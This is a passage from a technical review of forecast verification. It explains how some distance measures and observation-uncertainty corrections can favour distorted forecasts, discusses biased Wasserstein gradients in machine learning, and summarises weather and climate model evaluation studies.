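The same calculation applies to the earlier wind example, where the true wind has mean 8 m/s and variance 4, and the error variance is 1. Each posterior density of the truth has variance 0.8, and its mean varies from day to day with variance 3.2. A forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution should forecast a variance of 4. This forecast has the lowest expected Kullback-Leibler divergence and integrated quadratic distance, because the mixture of all the posterior densities is the distribution of the truth. The variance that minimizes the expected distance is 2.4 for the squared Hellinger distance and 0.8 for the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance.

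If the observed densities are normal with variance v and their means vary normally with variance τ², their mixture has variance v + τ². The forecast variance that minimizes the expected distance is v + τ²/2 for squared Hellinger and v for squared Wasserstein. As the instrument improves, v shrinks and τ² approaches the variance of the truth. With a nearly perfect instrument, the forecaster would therefore get the lowest expected distance by announcing about half the true variance under squared Hellinger and almost none under squared Wasserstein.

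Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* that, for a sample of k outcomes, the average quantile function consists of the expected values of the sorted outcomes: the expected smallest, the expected second smallest, and so on. They encountered small samples in HIV research, where some studies have fewer than ten viral sequences per patient. Treating such samples as the patients' true distributions pulls the estimated tails inward. A forecaster who believes in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 would therefore get the lowest expected squared order-2 distance by announcing a smaller standard deviation.

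| Outcomes in the sample | Standard deviation of the best forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.96 |

### The case for average quantiles

The average quantile function keeps the typical shape of the individual distributions. This makes it a poor forecast here, but it is also why Peng and colleagues prefer it as a summary of a population. If every patient has a two-humped distribution but the humps are in different places, the average quantile function also has two humps, while the mixture may blur them into one.

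Forecasters also average quantiles to combine several forecasts of the same quantity. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the averaged forecast has the same mean as the mixture of the forecasts but tends to be sharper, because the mixture's spread also includes the disagreement between forecasters. It cites theoretical and empirical comparisons that found averaging quantiles preferable overall, including when the individual forecasts have large biases.

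This evidence does not apply to scoring. Forecasters disagree partly because of their own mistakes, and a combined forecast may be better without that part of the disagreement. But when a forecaster does not know which density will be observed, the differences between the possible densities reflect real uncertainty about the outcome, so an honest forecast has to include them.

### When the failure matters

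When the observed density g is fixed and known, the best forecast is g itself, because all four measures are zero when f equals g and positive otherwise. An honest forecast can fail to get the lowest expected distance only when the forecaster has to commit before g is known.

Large samples also remove the advantage of a dishonest forecast. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a distance is asymptotically proper if the distance between a distribution and its own samples stays below a fixed limit and shrinks to zero as the samples grow. The honest forecast's expected distance then tends to zero, and no forecast can do better. The Wasserstein distance meets this condition for distributions with suitable finite moments, and the Hellinger distance meets it for outcomes in a fixed set of categories.

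The objection therefore matters little for the climate studies by Vissio, Arnold and their colleagues, which pooled thousands of days. Consecutive days are correlated, so these samples hold less information than their size suggests, but still far more than the small samples in the tables above. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues reply that the number of years or places often limits k, that it is hard to tell whether k is large enough, and that using a score divergence avoids the question. For a climate record of 30 annual maxima, the distortion would be a few per cent of the spread.

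Daily forecasts differ, however many days the evaluator scores, because each is compared with only its own single reading or observed density. Averaging over ten thousand days estimates the expected daily distance more precisely but does not change which forecast minimizes it. Under the Wasserstein distance, a forecaster who claims certainty every day would still do better than an honest one.

A test of equality checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from f by comparing the measured distance with the distances that chance alone would produce. Because this comparison allows for chance, an expected distance above zero for the true distribution is not a problem. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues therefore limit their warning to ranking.

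*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reproduce random distributions, uses this idea to correct the order-1 Wasserstein distance. It pools the model's sample with the reference sample, splits the pool at random 999 times, and subtracts the average distance between the halves. A result near zero means the two samples differ no more than expected by chance.

Subtracting such a term does not guarantee that an honest forecast ranks best. The proof for score divergences works because the subtracted term, the entropy of the sample, does not depend on the forecast. Here the subtracted term is the average distance between random halves of the pool, which varies with the forecast because the forecast supplies half of the pool.

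A simpler correction shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the evaluator has one outcome y and subtracts the expected distance between two independent draws x and x′ from the forecast, which gives the score E|x − y| − E|x − x′|. If the truth is normal with standard deviation 1, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0, but a forecast with the same mean and standard deviation 2 has an expected score of −0.47, and the score keeps falling without limit as the forecast widens. The correction therefore favors forecasts that are too wide instead of ones that are overconfident. Subtracting only half of E|x − x′| gives the CRPS, which is proper.

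### Biased gradients in machine learning

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they trained models with the Wasserstein distance. At each small step of training, the computer usually draws a few examples, calculates how the loss would change with each model parameter (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. This works reliably if the gradient from a small sample is right on average.

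Bellemare and colleagues proved in 2017 that an honest forecast does not always get the lowest expected Wasserstein distance, but does get the lowest expected Kullback-Leibler divergence and integrated quadratic (Cramér) distance. Among distances that integrate a power of the gap between the distribution functions, only the squared version has unbiased gradients. Bellemare and colleagues note that forecasters call a distance with this property a proper scoring rule.

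One example is a model that has to learn the probability of a yes-or-no event. If the true probability is 0.6 and each sample has one outcome, training drives the model's forecast to 1. With six outcomes per sample, the forecast settles at 2/3. If the true probability is 0.9 and each sample has five outcomes, the forecast also goes to 1, so the model treats a random event as certain. In each case, training leads the model to the median of the fraction of yes outcomes per sample, when it should lead to the mean.

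Bellemare and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed pair of distributions, the sample gradient of the order-1 distance approaches the true gradient as the sample grows. But for any sample size there are pairs of distributions for which the bias is at least 0.27, when the true gradient is only 1 or −1. The larger the sample, the closer together these distributions are, so the bias is worst near the end of training, when the model is almost right.

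They then trained a neural network to predict the year of a song, between 1922 and 2011, from 90 measured features. Training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest squared error on new songs, and even a lower Wasserstein loss than training on the sample Wasserstein loss. The network trained on the Cramér distance had a slightly worse logarithmic score than one trained on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as one would expect, since training on that divergence optimises the logarithmic score.

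In another experiment, Bellemare and colleagues used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. Given the left half of a face, a Wasserstein network produced nearly the same right half every time, while their Cramér network varied the hair, accessories and background. The researchers suggested that biased gradients caused the Wasserstein network's lack of variety.

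*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) weakened that explanation. It showed that in Wasserstein networks, and in a broader family that includes critics of the Cramér type, the gradients are unbiased while the critic stays fixed, but learning the critic from samples biases the gradients of the image-producing network. The Cramér network also learns part of its critic from samples, so unbiased gradients cannot fully account for the greater variety of its images. The results for simple probabilities still stand because they do not depend on a critic.

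Later work tried to repair the Wasserstein loss. *Learning with minibatch Wasserstein* (2019) averages the distance over many small batches and proves that the gradients of this average are unbiased, but the average can have its minimum at the wrong distribution. *Minibatch optimal transport distances; analysis and applications* (2021) therefore studies a corrected version, in which a distribution has zero loss against itself. The corrected loss can be negative for some pairs of distributions, so a wrong model can score better than the right one. In the paper's experiments, however, it was always positive and did better than the uncorrected version.

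If all the samples come from one unchanging distribution, the simplest remedy is to pool them until the sample is large. Weather forecasters cannot do this, because each day has its own distribution and only one outcome. Peng and colleagues show that if the samples from each distribution never exceed some fixed size, two populations of distributions can produce the same data and still have different average quantile functions, however many distributions the researcher samples. Their estimator recovers the average quantile function by adding assumptions about how the distributions vary. In simulations, it often did much better than treating each small sample as the true distribution.

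## What the observed density stands for

Under a score divergence, the best forecast to issue is the mixture of all the densities the evaluator might use after the event. The observed density can be a pooled sample of outcomes, an error density around one reading, or a posterior density of the truth. These choices give different mixtures, so the same distance can favour different forecasts even when the readings are identical.

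Suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each reading adds an independent normal error with variance 0.25. A forecaster who knows only this should announce a variance of 1.

### Counting the error twice

The readings have variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so a forecaster who expects to be scored against the bare reading with a proper score does best by forecasting a variance of 1.25. Pooling many readings into one sample gives the same result, because the pooled distribution also has variance 1.25.

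An evaluator who wants to allow for the instrument's error might replace each reading with its error density. A value drawn from that density is the truth plus the instrument's error plus a second error the evaluator has added. The mixture of these densities has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, which includes the instrument's error variance twice.

The posterior density for a reading y has mean 0.8y and variance 0.2. The means vary from day to day with variance 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8. Adding the posterior variance of 0.2 gives 1, the variance of the truth.

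For a normal forecast centred on 0, the logarithmic score depends on the square of the true value, which is unknown. Each method replaces this square with a different estimate.

| Method | Estimate of the squared truth | Average, and best forecast variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare reading | y² | 1.25 |
| Error density | y² + 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Posterior density | 0.64y² + 0.2 | 1 |
| Ferro's corrected score | y² − 0.25 | 1 |

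Averaging over the error density adds the error variance, which Ferro subtracts. The next table gives the expected logarithmic scores of three forecasts.

| Forecast variance | Bare reading | Error density | Posterior density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.544 | 1.669 | **1.419** |
| 1.25 | **1.531** | 1.631 | 1.431 |
| 1.5 | 1.538 | **1.622** | 1.455 |

In this example, the honest forecaster is 0.013 nats a day behind the best forecast when the evaluator ignores the observation error, and 0.047 behind when the evaluator tries to allow for it with an error density.

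A variance of 1.25 can be right. For example, someone who has bet on the official thermometer wants a forecast of its reading. Naveau and Bessac note that it may not be clear whether a weather centre is trying to forecast the true value or the observation.

The station readings used to build the Vienna wind ensembles already contained errors before anyone perturbed them, so the ensembles probably include the station error twice, except for whatever part the analysis averages out.

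### Forecasts sharper than the observation

Double counting hardly matters for a broad climate distribution. If daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 °C and the observation error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the best forecast variance rises from 25 to 25.5 °C². Double counting matters much more for sharp forecasts.

Let a forecaster know each day's truth up to a normal error with standard deviation s, and announce exactly that. The expected integrated quadratic distance from an error density with standard deviation ω is

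[2√(s² + ω²) − s − ω]/√π.

With ω = 0.5, the distance is 0.234 for s = 0.5, 0.207 for s = 0.29 and 0.282 for s = 0. It falls as the forecast improves until s is about 58 per cent of ω, and then rises again. A forecaster who knew the truth exactly would get 0.117 by announcing a variance of 0.5 instead of zero. The CRPS against the bare reading also gets worse as the forecast improves, but only once s is below about 41 per cent of ω.

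Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007), in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*, warn that performance measured by the Brier score can get worse once the forecast error is smaller than the observation error. They think this is quite conceivable at short range. They also doubt whether treating the observation as a probability distribution is fully satisfactory, because it still tests how well the forecast fits the observation rather than reality.

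*Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty* (Mittermaier and Stephenson, 2015) reports a related objection that Neill Bowler of the British Met Office made in 2006. Bowler argued that a perfect forecast should get a perfect score however poor the observing network is, and that describing the observation as a density penalizes such a forecast. Ferro's method gives a perfect forecast a perfect score on average, because the forecast's corrected squared error averages zero.

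Judging by Mittermaier and Stephenson's figures, temperature forecasts do not yet seem to have reached the point where improvement lowers the score. At Heathrow in 2014, corrected forecasts 6 to 33 hours ahead differed from the thermometer reading by 0.6 to 0.8 °C on average. British stations take the reading ten minutes before the hour, while the forecast is for the hour. That mismatch alone would give a perfect forecast an average error of 0.22 °C in June 2013. If both errors are roughly normal, the timing error has a variance of about 0.08 and the total error a variance of about 0.8. Scoring against an error density for the timing alone would then favour a forecast variance about a fifth too large.

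### A corrected score is a density distance plus a constant

The conditional score that Bessac and Naveau use to correct for error ranks forecasts exactly as a score divergence does. Let p be the posterior density of the truth X given the reading y. Their score is the average of a proper score s over p, so the definition of the score divergence d gives

E[s(f, X) | Y = y] = s(f, p) = d(f, p) + s(p, p).

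The last term is the entropy of the posterior. It cancels when two forecasts are compared, so the corrected score and the distance rank them in the same order and by the same margin. This holds for each reading, not only on average.

For the logarithmic score, s(f, p) is the cross-entropy and d(f, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Weijs and Van De Giesen derived the same two quantities from information theory. In the earlier wind example, with a reading of 5 m/s and a forecast with mean 8 and variance 4, the corrected logarithmic score of 2.432 is a divergence of 1.125 plus an entropy of 1.307. The corrected CRPS of 1.575 m/s is an integrated quadratic distance of 1.070 plus an entropy of 0.505.

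The choice between score and distance is then mostly a matter of presentation. Bessac and Naveau show that the corrected score estimates the score against the truth with the smallest mean squared error. The distance has the advantage of being zero when the forecast matches the posterior.

The identity also makes the method easy to apply when the posterior has no simple formula. Bessac and Naveau suggest simulating draws from it. The evaluator can then average the ordinary score over the draws with existing software.

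No such identity holds for the Hellinger and Wasserstein distances, because neither is the divergence of a proper score. Ferro's score is not a distance from the posterior either.

The algebra works for any density, so averaging a proper score over an error density also gives a divergence plus an entropy. The double counting comes from the error density, so changing the distance would not remove it.

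### Widening the forecast or spreading the observation

*Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems* (Candille and Talagrand, 2008) compares two ways of allowing for observation error. The journal printed it twice in 2008, and a retraction notice (2008) withdrew the first printing. The results below come from the reissued version, in volume 134, pages 959 to 971.

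Their *perturbed-ensemble* method widens the forecast with random errors, as Saetra and colleagues did. Their *observational-probability* method leaves the forecast unchanged and turns each reading and its assumed error into a probability distribution. For a yes-or-no event, the observation is then a probability, such as 0.84, instead of 0 or 1. The standard scores still work with this method, but the rank histogram does not.

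In simulations by Candille and Talagrand, widening the forecast improved reliability compared with ignoring the observation error, and hardly changed resolution. Spreading the observation made reliability worse and resolution better. Compared with the scores that error-free observations would have given, widening the forecast left reliability the same but lowered resolution. Spreading the observation made reliability worse, and improved resolution only if the observation error was below a certain size. Results from the operational Canadian ensemble agreed with the simulations.

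A calculation shows where double counting occurs. Let the event be that the truth is above 0. Suppose the truth has variance 1 and a forecaster can predict 0.75 of that variance each day, so that an honest forecast has variance 0.25. The error variance is again 0.25.

On a day with a forecast mean of 0.5, the honest forecast correctly gives the event a probability of 84 per cent. Over many such days, 76 per cent of the readings are above 0, because errors push some of them below. If the evaluator uses an error density to convert each reading into a probability, the average is 72 per cent. The forecast therefore looks overconfident if the evaluator ignores the error, and more so if the evaluator converts the readings, because the conversion counts the error a second time.

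The table gives the results over all days. Resolution and the reliability penalty are expressed as fractions of the uncertainty, which is the Brier score of a forecast that always equals the long-run frequency. Resolution minus the reliability penalty is the Brier skill score.

| Method | Resolution | Reliability penalty | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the truth | 0.540 | 0 | 0.540 |
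| Ignore the error | 0.410 | 0.013 | 0.396 |
| Widen the forecast | 0.410 | 0 | 0.410 |
| Spread the observation | 0.532 | 0.054 | 0.477 |

Reliability and resolution change in the same directions as in Candille and Talagrand's simulations. Spreading the observation gives a higher resolution than scoring against the truth when the error variance is below about 0.23.

Double counting explains the loss of reliability but not the gain in resolution. The extra error pulls the average outcomes on different kinds of day closer together, which should lower resolution. Resolution rises because the evaluator divides by the uncertainty, which falls from 0.25 to 0.157. The uncertainty falls because probabilities such as 0.84 and 0.30 vary less than ones and zeros. The difference of 0.093 is the average entropy of the observations under the Brier score. Adding it back to the uncertainty lowers resolution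 to 0.333, which is worse than when the error is ignored. This explanation assumes that Candille and Talagrand also divided by the uncertainty of the observed probabilities, as the limit on the size of the error suggests.

### Rain within a grid box

Santos and Ghelli (2011), in *Observational probability method to assess ensemble precipitation forecasts*, took the observed density from the distribution of rainfall measured within each grid box of the forecast model. Its width therefore represents differences between places, not instrument error. They scored the European Centre's ensemble and the Spanish weather agency's short-range ensemble.

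As in Candille and Talagrand's simulations, resolution improved and reliability became much worse. Reliability worsened most at low rainfall thresholds and in boxes where the distribution of rain was most asymmetric. The overall Brier skill score improved except at low thresholds.

A mismatch between what the model forecasts and what the gauges measure explains the results better than double counting in the strict sense. Gauges in different parts of a box really do receive different amounts, so the evaluator is not adding a second copy of an error that the readings already contain.

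Suppose a box has ten gauges, of which eight are dry, one reads 2 mm and one reads 8 mm, so the average is 1 mm. A model that forecasts this average perfectly gives a 100 per cent chance of more than 0.5 mm, but only 20 per cent of the gauges exceed that amount, so the squared difference is 0.64. For a threshold of 5 mm, the model gives a 0 per cent chance and 10 per cent of the gauges exceed it, so the squared difference is only 0.01. If all ten gauges had read close to 1 mm, there would be no penalty at either threshold. A low threshold and an asymmetric distribution therefore make the mismatch worse, as Santos and Ghelli found.

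If the forecast is for a random point in the box, the spread between gauges belongs in the observed density, and the loss of reliability is a real fault of the forecast. If the forecast is for the box average, the evaluator should compare it with an uncertain estimate of that average, which is usually much narrower than the spread between gauges.

### The posterior needs a prior

The error density also depends on a prior, so avoiding a prior is not a reason to prefer it. It is the posterior for someone who thinks that every true value, however extreme, is equally likely. In the example, that belief makes 1.5 the best forecast variance.

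A rough prior is much better than the bare reading. If the true variance is 1, the best forecast variance is 1.21 when the evaluator assumes a true variance of 2, and 0.72 when the evaluator assumes 0.5. For any assumed variance between about 0.6 and 2.4, an honest forecaster loses less than under the bare reading.

A long-run prior has a more serious fault when forecasts change from day to day, as the skilful wind forecaster's did earlier. In the yes-or-no example, the posterior with a long-run prior gives a reliability penalty of 0.067, compared with 0.054 for the error density. The posterior gave the right answer of 1 earlier only because the forecaster in that case knew no more than the prior contained.

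The remedy is to include the day's forecast in the prior. If Z is the information on which the forecast is based, the score is averaged over the density of the truth given both Z and the reading. This average has the same expected value as the score against the truth, because the forecast is fixed once Z is known. Naveau and Bessac propose such a score in the 2018 version of their work and show that using Z as well as the reading lowers its variance.

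### When the analysis comes from one forecaster's model

Weather centres already combine forecasts and readings in this way to make an analysis. The analysis may therefore favour the centre whose model supplied the starting forecast, called the background.

In this example, two equally good centres, A and B, forecast a quantity with independent errors, each with variance 0.25. The reading also has an error variance of 0.25, and the usual range of the quantity is too wide to be informative. A's analysis is the average of A's forecast and the reading, and has an error variance of 0.125. An ideal analysis ensemble spreads around that average with the same variance. The table gives the mean squared error an evaluator would find for each centre.

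| Compared with | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The reading plus a second random error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A's analysis | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| A random member of A's analysis ensemble | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A random member of a third centre's analysis ensemble | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When both forecasts are verified against A's analysis, B's error is three times as large as A's, although the centres are equally good. Verifying against a random member of A's analysis ensemble gives the correct error for A but twice the correct error for B. For A, the ensemble is a posterior, because it already takes A's forecast into account. For B, it behaves like an error density, so the analysis error is counted twice. A third centre's analysis, if its errors are independent of both A's and B's, gives A and B equal errors but overstates both.

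In *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015) prove the general result for mean squared error. Verifying against a random analysis member gives the same error as verifying against the truth if the analysis makes the best use of the observations, the ensemble's spread matches the error of its mean, the ensemble is large, and the forecast is the background of that analysis. They also show that perturbed observations cannot replace the truth, because the measured squared error is then too large by twice the observation error variance.

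They tested this on the logistic map, a chaotic equation with one variable, using 400 ensemble members and 200,000 cycles of forecast and analysis. They varied the size of the background error that the assimilation system assumed. When the assumed size was correct, at about 0.049, verifying against a perturbed analysis gave the same result as verifying against the truth. When it was too small, the system gave the observations too little weight, and the perturbed analysis made the forecasts look better than they were. The unperturbed analysis always made them look better than they were.

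This bias can also lead a centre that tunes its system against its own analyses to trust its model too much and its observations too little. The true forecast error was smallest when the system assumed a background error of about 0.036, but the best value appeared to be about 0.026 when judged against the unperturbed analysis and about 0.030 when judged against perturbed analyses.

Bowler and colleagues then compared the methods on a month of Met Office ensemble forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. Outside the tropics, for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, the error against perturbed analyses was close to the error against observations after correction for an assumed observation error of 9.4 m. At longer lead times, the error against perturbed analyses was larger. This fits the theory, since a forecast made days earlier is no longer the background of the analysis.

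An evaluator could try to treat two centres fairly by including both of their forecasts in the posterior. Naveau and Bessac list this option alongside a posterior based on either centre's forecast alone, and state that all of these give proper scores. That is true for a fixed forecast density, but the table shows that a posterior that includes only A's daily forecast is biased against B's. When the posterior includes both forecasts with the correct weights, each centre gets the right value of 0.25.

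To weight the forecasts correctly, however, the evaluator has to know how accurate they are, which is what the verification was meant to find out. Suppose B's error variance is really 0.5, but the evaluator weights both forecasts equally, as if each had an error variance of 0.25. The measured errors are then 0.28 for A and 0.36 for B, so the measured difference is only a third of the real one.

Scoring against observations that neither forecast has used avoids this circularity. Ferro's method, which subtracts the observation error variance from the squared error, needs no prior and gives 0.25 for both centres in the example. But Bowler and colleagues note that observation errors are often poorly known and that conventional observations are scarce over the oceans, so an analysis may be the only reference for much of the globe. Ramon and colleagues warn against choosing such a reference arbitrarily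 when verifying seasonal forecasts. A sensible precaution is to repeat the ranking with analyses from several centres and leave out each centre's score against its own analysis.

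## What happened when real forecasts were compared

Few researchers have scored real forecasts against uncertain observations while varying both the measure and the observations. In those studies, changing the observations usually affected the results more than changing the measure did. The evidence is limited because none of the studies below used the Hellinger or Wasserstein distance, and some scored only one forecasting system.

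### Six measures and two observation ensembles over the Alps

For the cold front of June 2007, Kloiber used one forecast ensemble of 16 members and two observation ensembles of 50 members each. Both observation ensembles came from perturbing the same analysis of surface stations with random spatial patterns. One was based on errors of equal size at every station, while the other used errors estimated from a month of quality-control results and had a much narrower spread.

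The worked example is a 27-hour forecast of wind speed in Vienna, valid at 15:00 UTC on 21 June. Its integrated quadratic distance from the wider observation ensemble was about half its CRPS against the ordinary single analysis. Kloiber suggests that this gap could show how observation uncertainty affects the score. However, much of such a gap arises automatically because the distance leaves out the entropy of the observations, which is the same for every forecast.

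Kloiber first fitted normal curves to the ensembles, then replaced them with kernel smoothing, which assumes no particular shape. In the worked case, this raised the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.34 to 0.47 and lowered the measure based on receiver operating characteristic curves from 0.23 to 0.20. The integrated quadratic distance also fell, while the CRPS rose. The table gives the typical size of these changes across the whole study.

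| What changed | Measure | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing instead of normal curves | Kullback-Leibler divergence | about 30% |
| Kernel smoothing instead of normal curves | Measure based on receiver operating characteristic curves | up to 20% |
| Random resampling of the observation members | Integrated quadratic distance | about 10% |
| The other observation ensemble | Integrated quadratic distance | about 50% |

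The choice of observation ensemble had the largest effect. Resampling has a small effect because it measures only the chance variation in which 50 members the method produced, and cannot detect that an ensemble assumes the wrong station error. Kloiber could run only 50 resamples, where textbooks suggest 1,000, but more resamples would mainly make the 10 per cent estimate steadier. In one example, resampling the forecast members as well made the range about four times as wide.

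The uncertainty was larger for a simpler score, the error of the forecast members' average. At 15:00 on 21 June, that average differed from the single analysis by 1.1 m/s. When Kloiber replaced the analysis with individual members of the wider observation ensemble, the error ranged from about 0.8 to 2.4 m/s, and with the narrower ensemble it ranged from about 0.8 to 1.3 m/s.

The six measures mostly rose and fell together over the 54 hours of the study, with the worst scores around the passage of the front and at the end. The main exceptions were the three histogram measures, which used ten bins and worked poorly when one bin held nearly all the members of a narrow ensemble.

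The narrower observation ensemble generally made the forecast look worse. The same happens in the wind example, where forecast A has a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s and is 1 m/s off-centre. If the standard deviation of the observed density falls from 1 to 0.3 m/s, forecast A's integrated quadratic distance rises from 0.244 to 0.457 m/s, although the forecast has not changed. One exception was at noon on 20 June, when the real forecast started. The distance was then 0.9 m/s from the wider ensemble and 0.6 m/s from the narrower one, presumably because the narrower ensemble lay closer to the forecast.

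Kloiber leaves open which spread is right. Comparing forecast and observation ensembles cannot settle this, because a wide observation ensemble makes a wide forecast score better whether or not the instruments are that uncertain. One possible test is to withhold some stations from the analysis and count how often their readings fall inside the observation ensemble.

The method also worked better for some quantities than for others:

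- **Rain:** The scores were excellent while it was dry and poor once it rained, so Kloiber judged precipitation unusable for this kind of comparison and suggested scoring threshold events or using spatial methods.
- **Pressure:** The observation ensemble had a spread of only about 1 hPa, but the forecast spread reached 4 to 6 hPa as the front approached. Pressure readings are so accurate that an observation ensemble may add little.
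- **Potential temperature:** High scores came more often from a forecast in the wrong place than from a difference in spread.

Wind scores for noon on 21 June were worst over the western Alps and around the Adriatic with both observation ensembles, so the choice of ensemble changed the size of the scores much more than where they were worst. The study covered only one forecasting system and one weather event, so it cannot show whether the six measures would rank competing forecasts differently.

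### Climate models as close as two reanalyses

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ranked 15 climate models on the highest temperature of each year from 1961 to 1990, using one run of each model at 154 grid boxes covering much of Europe. For the observed density at each box, they pooled the 30 annual maxima for the same years from a reanalysis. They used two reanalyses, ERA-40 from the European Centre and NCEP-1 from the United States, and averaged the distances between the modelled and observed densities over the boxes.

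The integrated quadratic distance and the mean value divergence, which is the squared difference between the means, gave similar rankings of the models. This suggests that the models differed mainly in their mean annual maximum temperature, and less in the spread or shape of the distribution.

Scores can rank models differently even when every error is a shift, because the rankings also depend on how one averages over places. Suppose one model is exactly right in one box and 4 °C too warm in another, while a second is 2.5 °C too warm in both. The average squared error is 8 for the first model and 6.25 for the second, so it favours the second. The integrated quadratic distance would usually favour the first, because it grows roughly in proportion to the shift when the shift is large. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues write that the best way to average deserves further study.

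Three models (ECHAM5/MPI-OM from Germany, GFDL-CM2.1 from the United States and MRI-CGCM2.3.2 from Japan) were about as far from the reanalyses as the reanalyses were from each other. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues regard this as the best performance one could reasonably hope for. The reanalyses disagreed most near coasts, especially around the Mediterranean and on the eastern shore of the Baltic.

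The order of these three models is therefore uncertain, and a slightly better score against one reanalysis is weak evidence that a model is better. The square root of the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if a model is as far from ERA-40 as ERA-40 is from NCEP-1, its distance from NCEP-1 can be anything from zero to four times that distance.

The reanalyses reconstruct the same 30 years, while a climate model produces its own sequence of hot and cool summers. Even a perfect model would therefore have a distance above zero by chance. For two independent samples of 30 values from one normal distribution, the expected integrated quadratic distance is about 0.04 standard deviations, or about 0.08 °C if annual maxima have a standard deviation of 2 °C.

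Observation uncertainty also matters where stations are dense. *What is the role of the observational dataset in the evaluation* tested how much the ranking of regional climate models over Spain depends on the reference dataset. The uncertainty in the observations was comparable to that in the models, at least when reanalysis data supplied the conditions at the edges of the model area.

Seasonal forecasts have the same problem. *Seasonal to annual ocean forecasting skill* reports that random perturbations in an ocean model improved the reliability of its forecasts from the third month and their skill from the eighth, but that observation uncertainty affected the assessment of that skill. As one remedy, Ramon and colleagues consider an ensemble reanalysis, which provides several reconstructions of the same past weather. An ensemble from one centre can still be too narrow, because its members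 may all share the errors of that centre's model.

### Uncertain rainfall over river catchments

Rainfall is the clearest case where the choice of measure mattered more. In *The skill of probabilistic precipitation forecasts under observational uncertainties*, Pappenberger, Ghelli and colleagues (2009) scored ensemble forecasts of average rainfall over river catchments for the 43 days from 20 July to 31 August 2002. They represented each observed average as a probability distribution that allowed for gauge errors, the uneven gauge network and the interpolation between gauges.

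Four different interpolation methods gave similar results. Allowing for observation uncertainty had a clearer effect on the rank histograms and the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence) than on the Brier skill score and the ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error.

A measure based on thresholds can miss changes in the observed density. Suppose the observed catchment average is 12 mm, and the forecast is normal with mean 10 mm and standard deviation 4 mm. If the standard deviation of the observation rises from 1 to 2 mm, the observed probability of more than 5 mm stays above 99.9 per cent, so the Brier score for that event hardly changes, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from 1.04 to 0.44 nats.

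However, most of that fall comes from the entropy, and the cross-entropy rises only from 2.46 to 2.56 nats. A strong response to observation uncertainty therefore does not prove that a measure ranks forecasts better.

The effect on the Brier skill score could also be modest because larger changes partly offset each other, like those in resolution and reliability that Santos and Ghelli found. Pappenberger and colleagues' case study covers only 43 days of rain. It recommends taking observation uncertainty into account, but that does not settle which measure to use.

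### When the observation is a frequency in a neighbourhood

A rain forecast can predict the right showers but place them a few kilometres from where they fell. Some evaluators allow for this by replacing the observation at each point with a frequency, such as the share of nearby grid cells that had more than 5 mm, and calculating the same share from the forecast. As with the gauge readings within a grid box, the width of the observed distribution then comes from differences between places.

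Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score*, studied two scores of this kind. The Brier divergence skill score sums the squared differences between forecast and observed frequencies, divides by the same sum for a reference forecast such as the long-run average, and subtracts the result from 1. The older fractions skill score uses a reference calculated partly from the forecast under test. Higher scores are better for both. The study is theoretical and scores no real forecasts, but it identifies errors that could raise a real forecast's score.

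Suppose the forecast and observed frequencies have the same mean and a correlation of 0.5, and the reference forecast has the same mean and standard deviation as the observations but no correlation with them. A forecast with the same standard deviation as the observations gets a Brier divergence skill score of 0.5. Halving the forecast's standard deviation raises the score to 0.625. If the correlation is positive, the score is highest when the forecast's standard deviation equals the observed one multiplied by the correlation.

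Antonio treats this as a form of the "double penalty" problem, in which a misplaced shower is penalized both where the forecast put it and where it fell. That complaint is fair for a forecast map meant to look like a real day's weather, but weaker for a probabilistic forecast. A forecaster who is unsure where the showers will fall should give moderate probabilities over a wide area, and these honest probabilities vary less than the observed frequencies by exactly this factor.

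The fractions skill score rewards smooth forecasts less. If the observed frequencies also have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the best reduction in variation raises this score only from 0.750 to 0.774. But the score can reward a forecaster for predicting rain too often. In the same example, a forecast with the right variation but a mean frequency 30 per cent too high scores 0.768, against 0.750 when the mean is also right. Antonio therefore recommends using the fractions skill score only after removing errors in the mean frequency, for instance by defining heavy rain as the top few per cent of values in each dataset. This step is unnecessary for the Brier divergence skill score, because a forecast always scores best when its mean frequency matches the observed one.

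### Record heat in 2022

The distinction between an average forecast and a realistic one also matters for AI weather models, which learn from past analyses instead of solving physical equations. Several studies had found that these models underestimate record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that those studies compared different kinds of forecast. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. A single run of a physics-based model is one possible outcome, so it can reach extreme values.

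The comparison covered ensemble forecasts of air temperature over all land areas in 2022, up to five days ahead. The AI ensembles were WeatherGen, with 56 members, and WeatherNext2, with 64. The European Centre's physics-based ensemble had 50 members, and was also tested with a statistical correction for its usual errors. A record was any temperature above the highest value for the same place, month and hour in the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2017.

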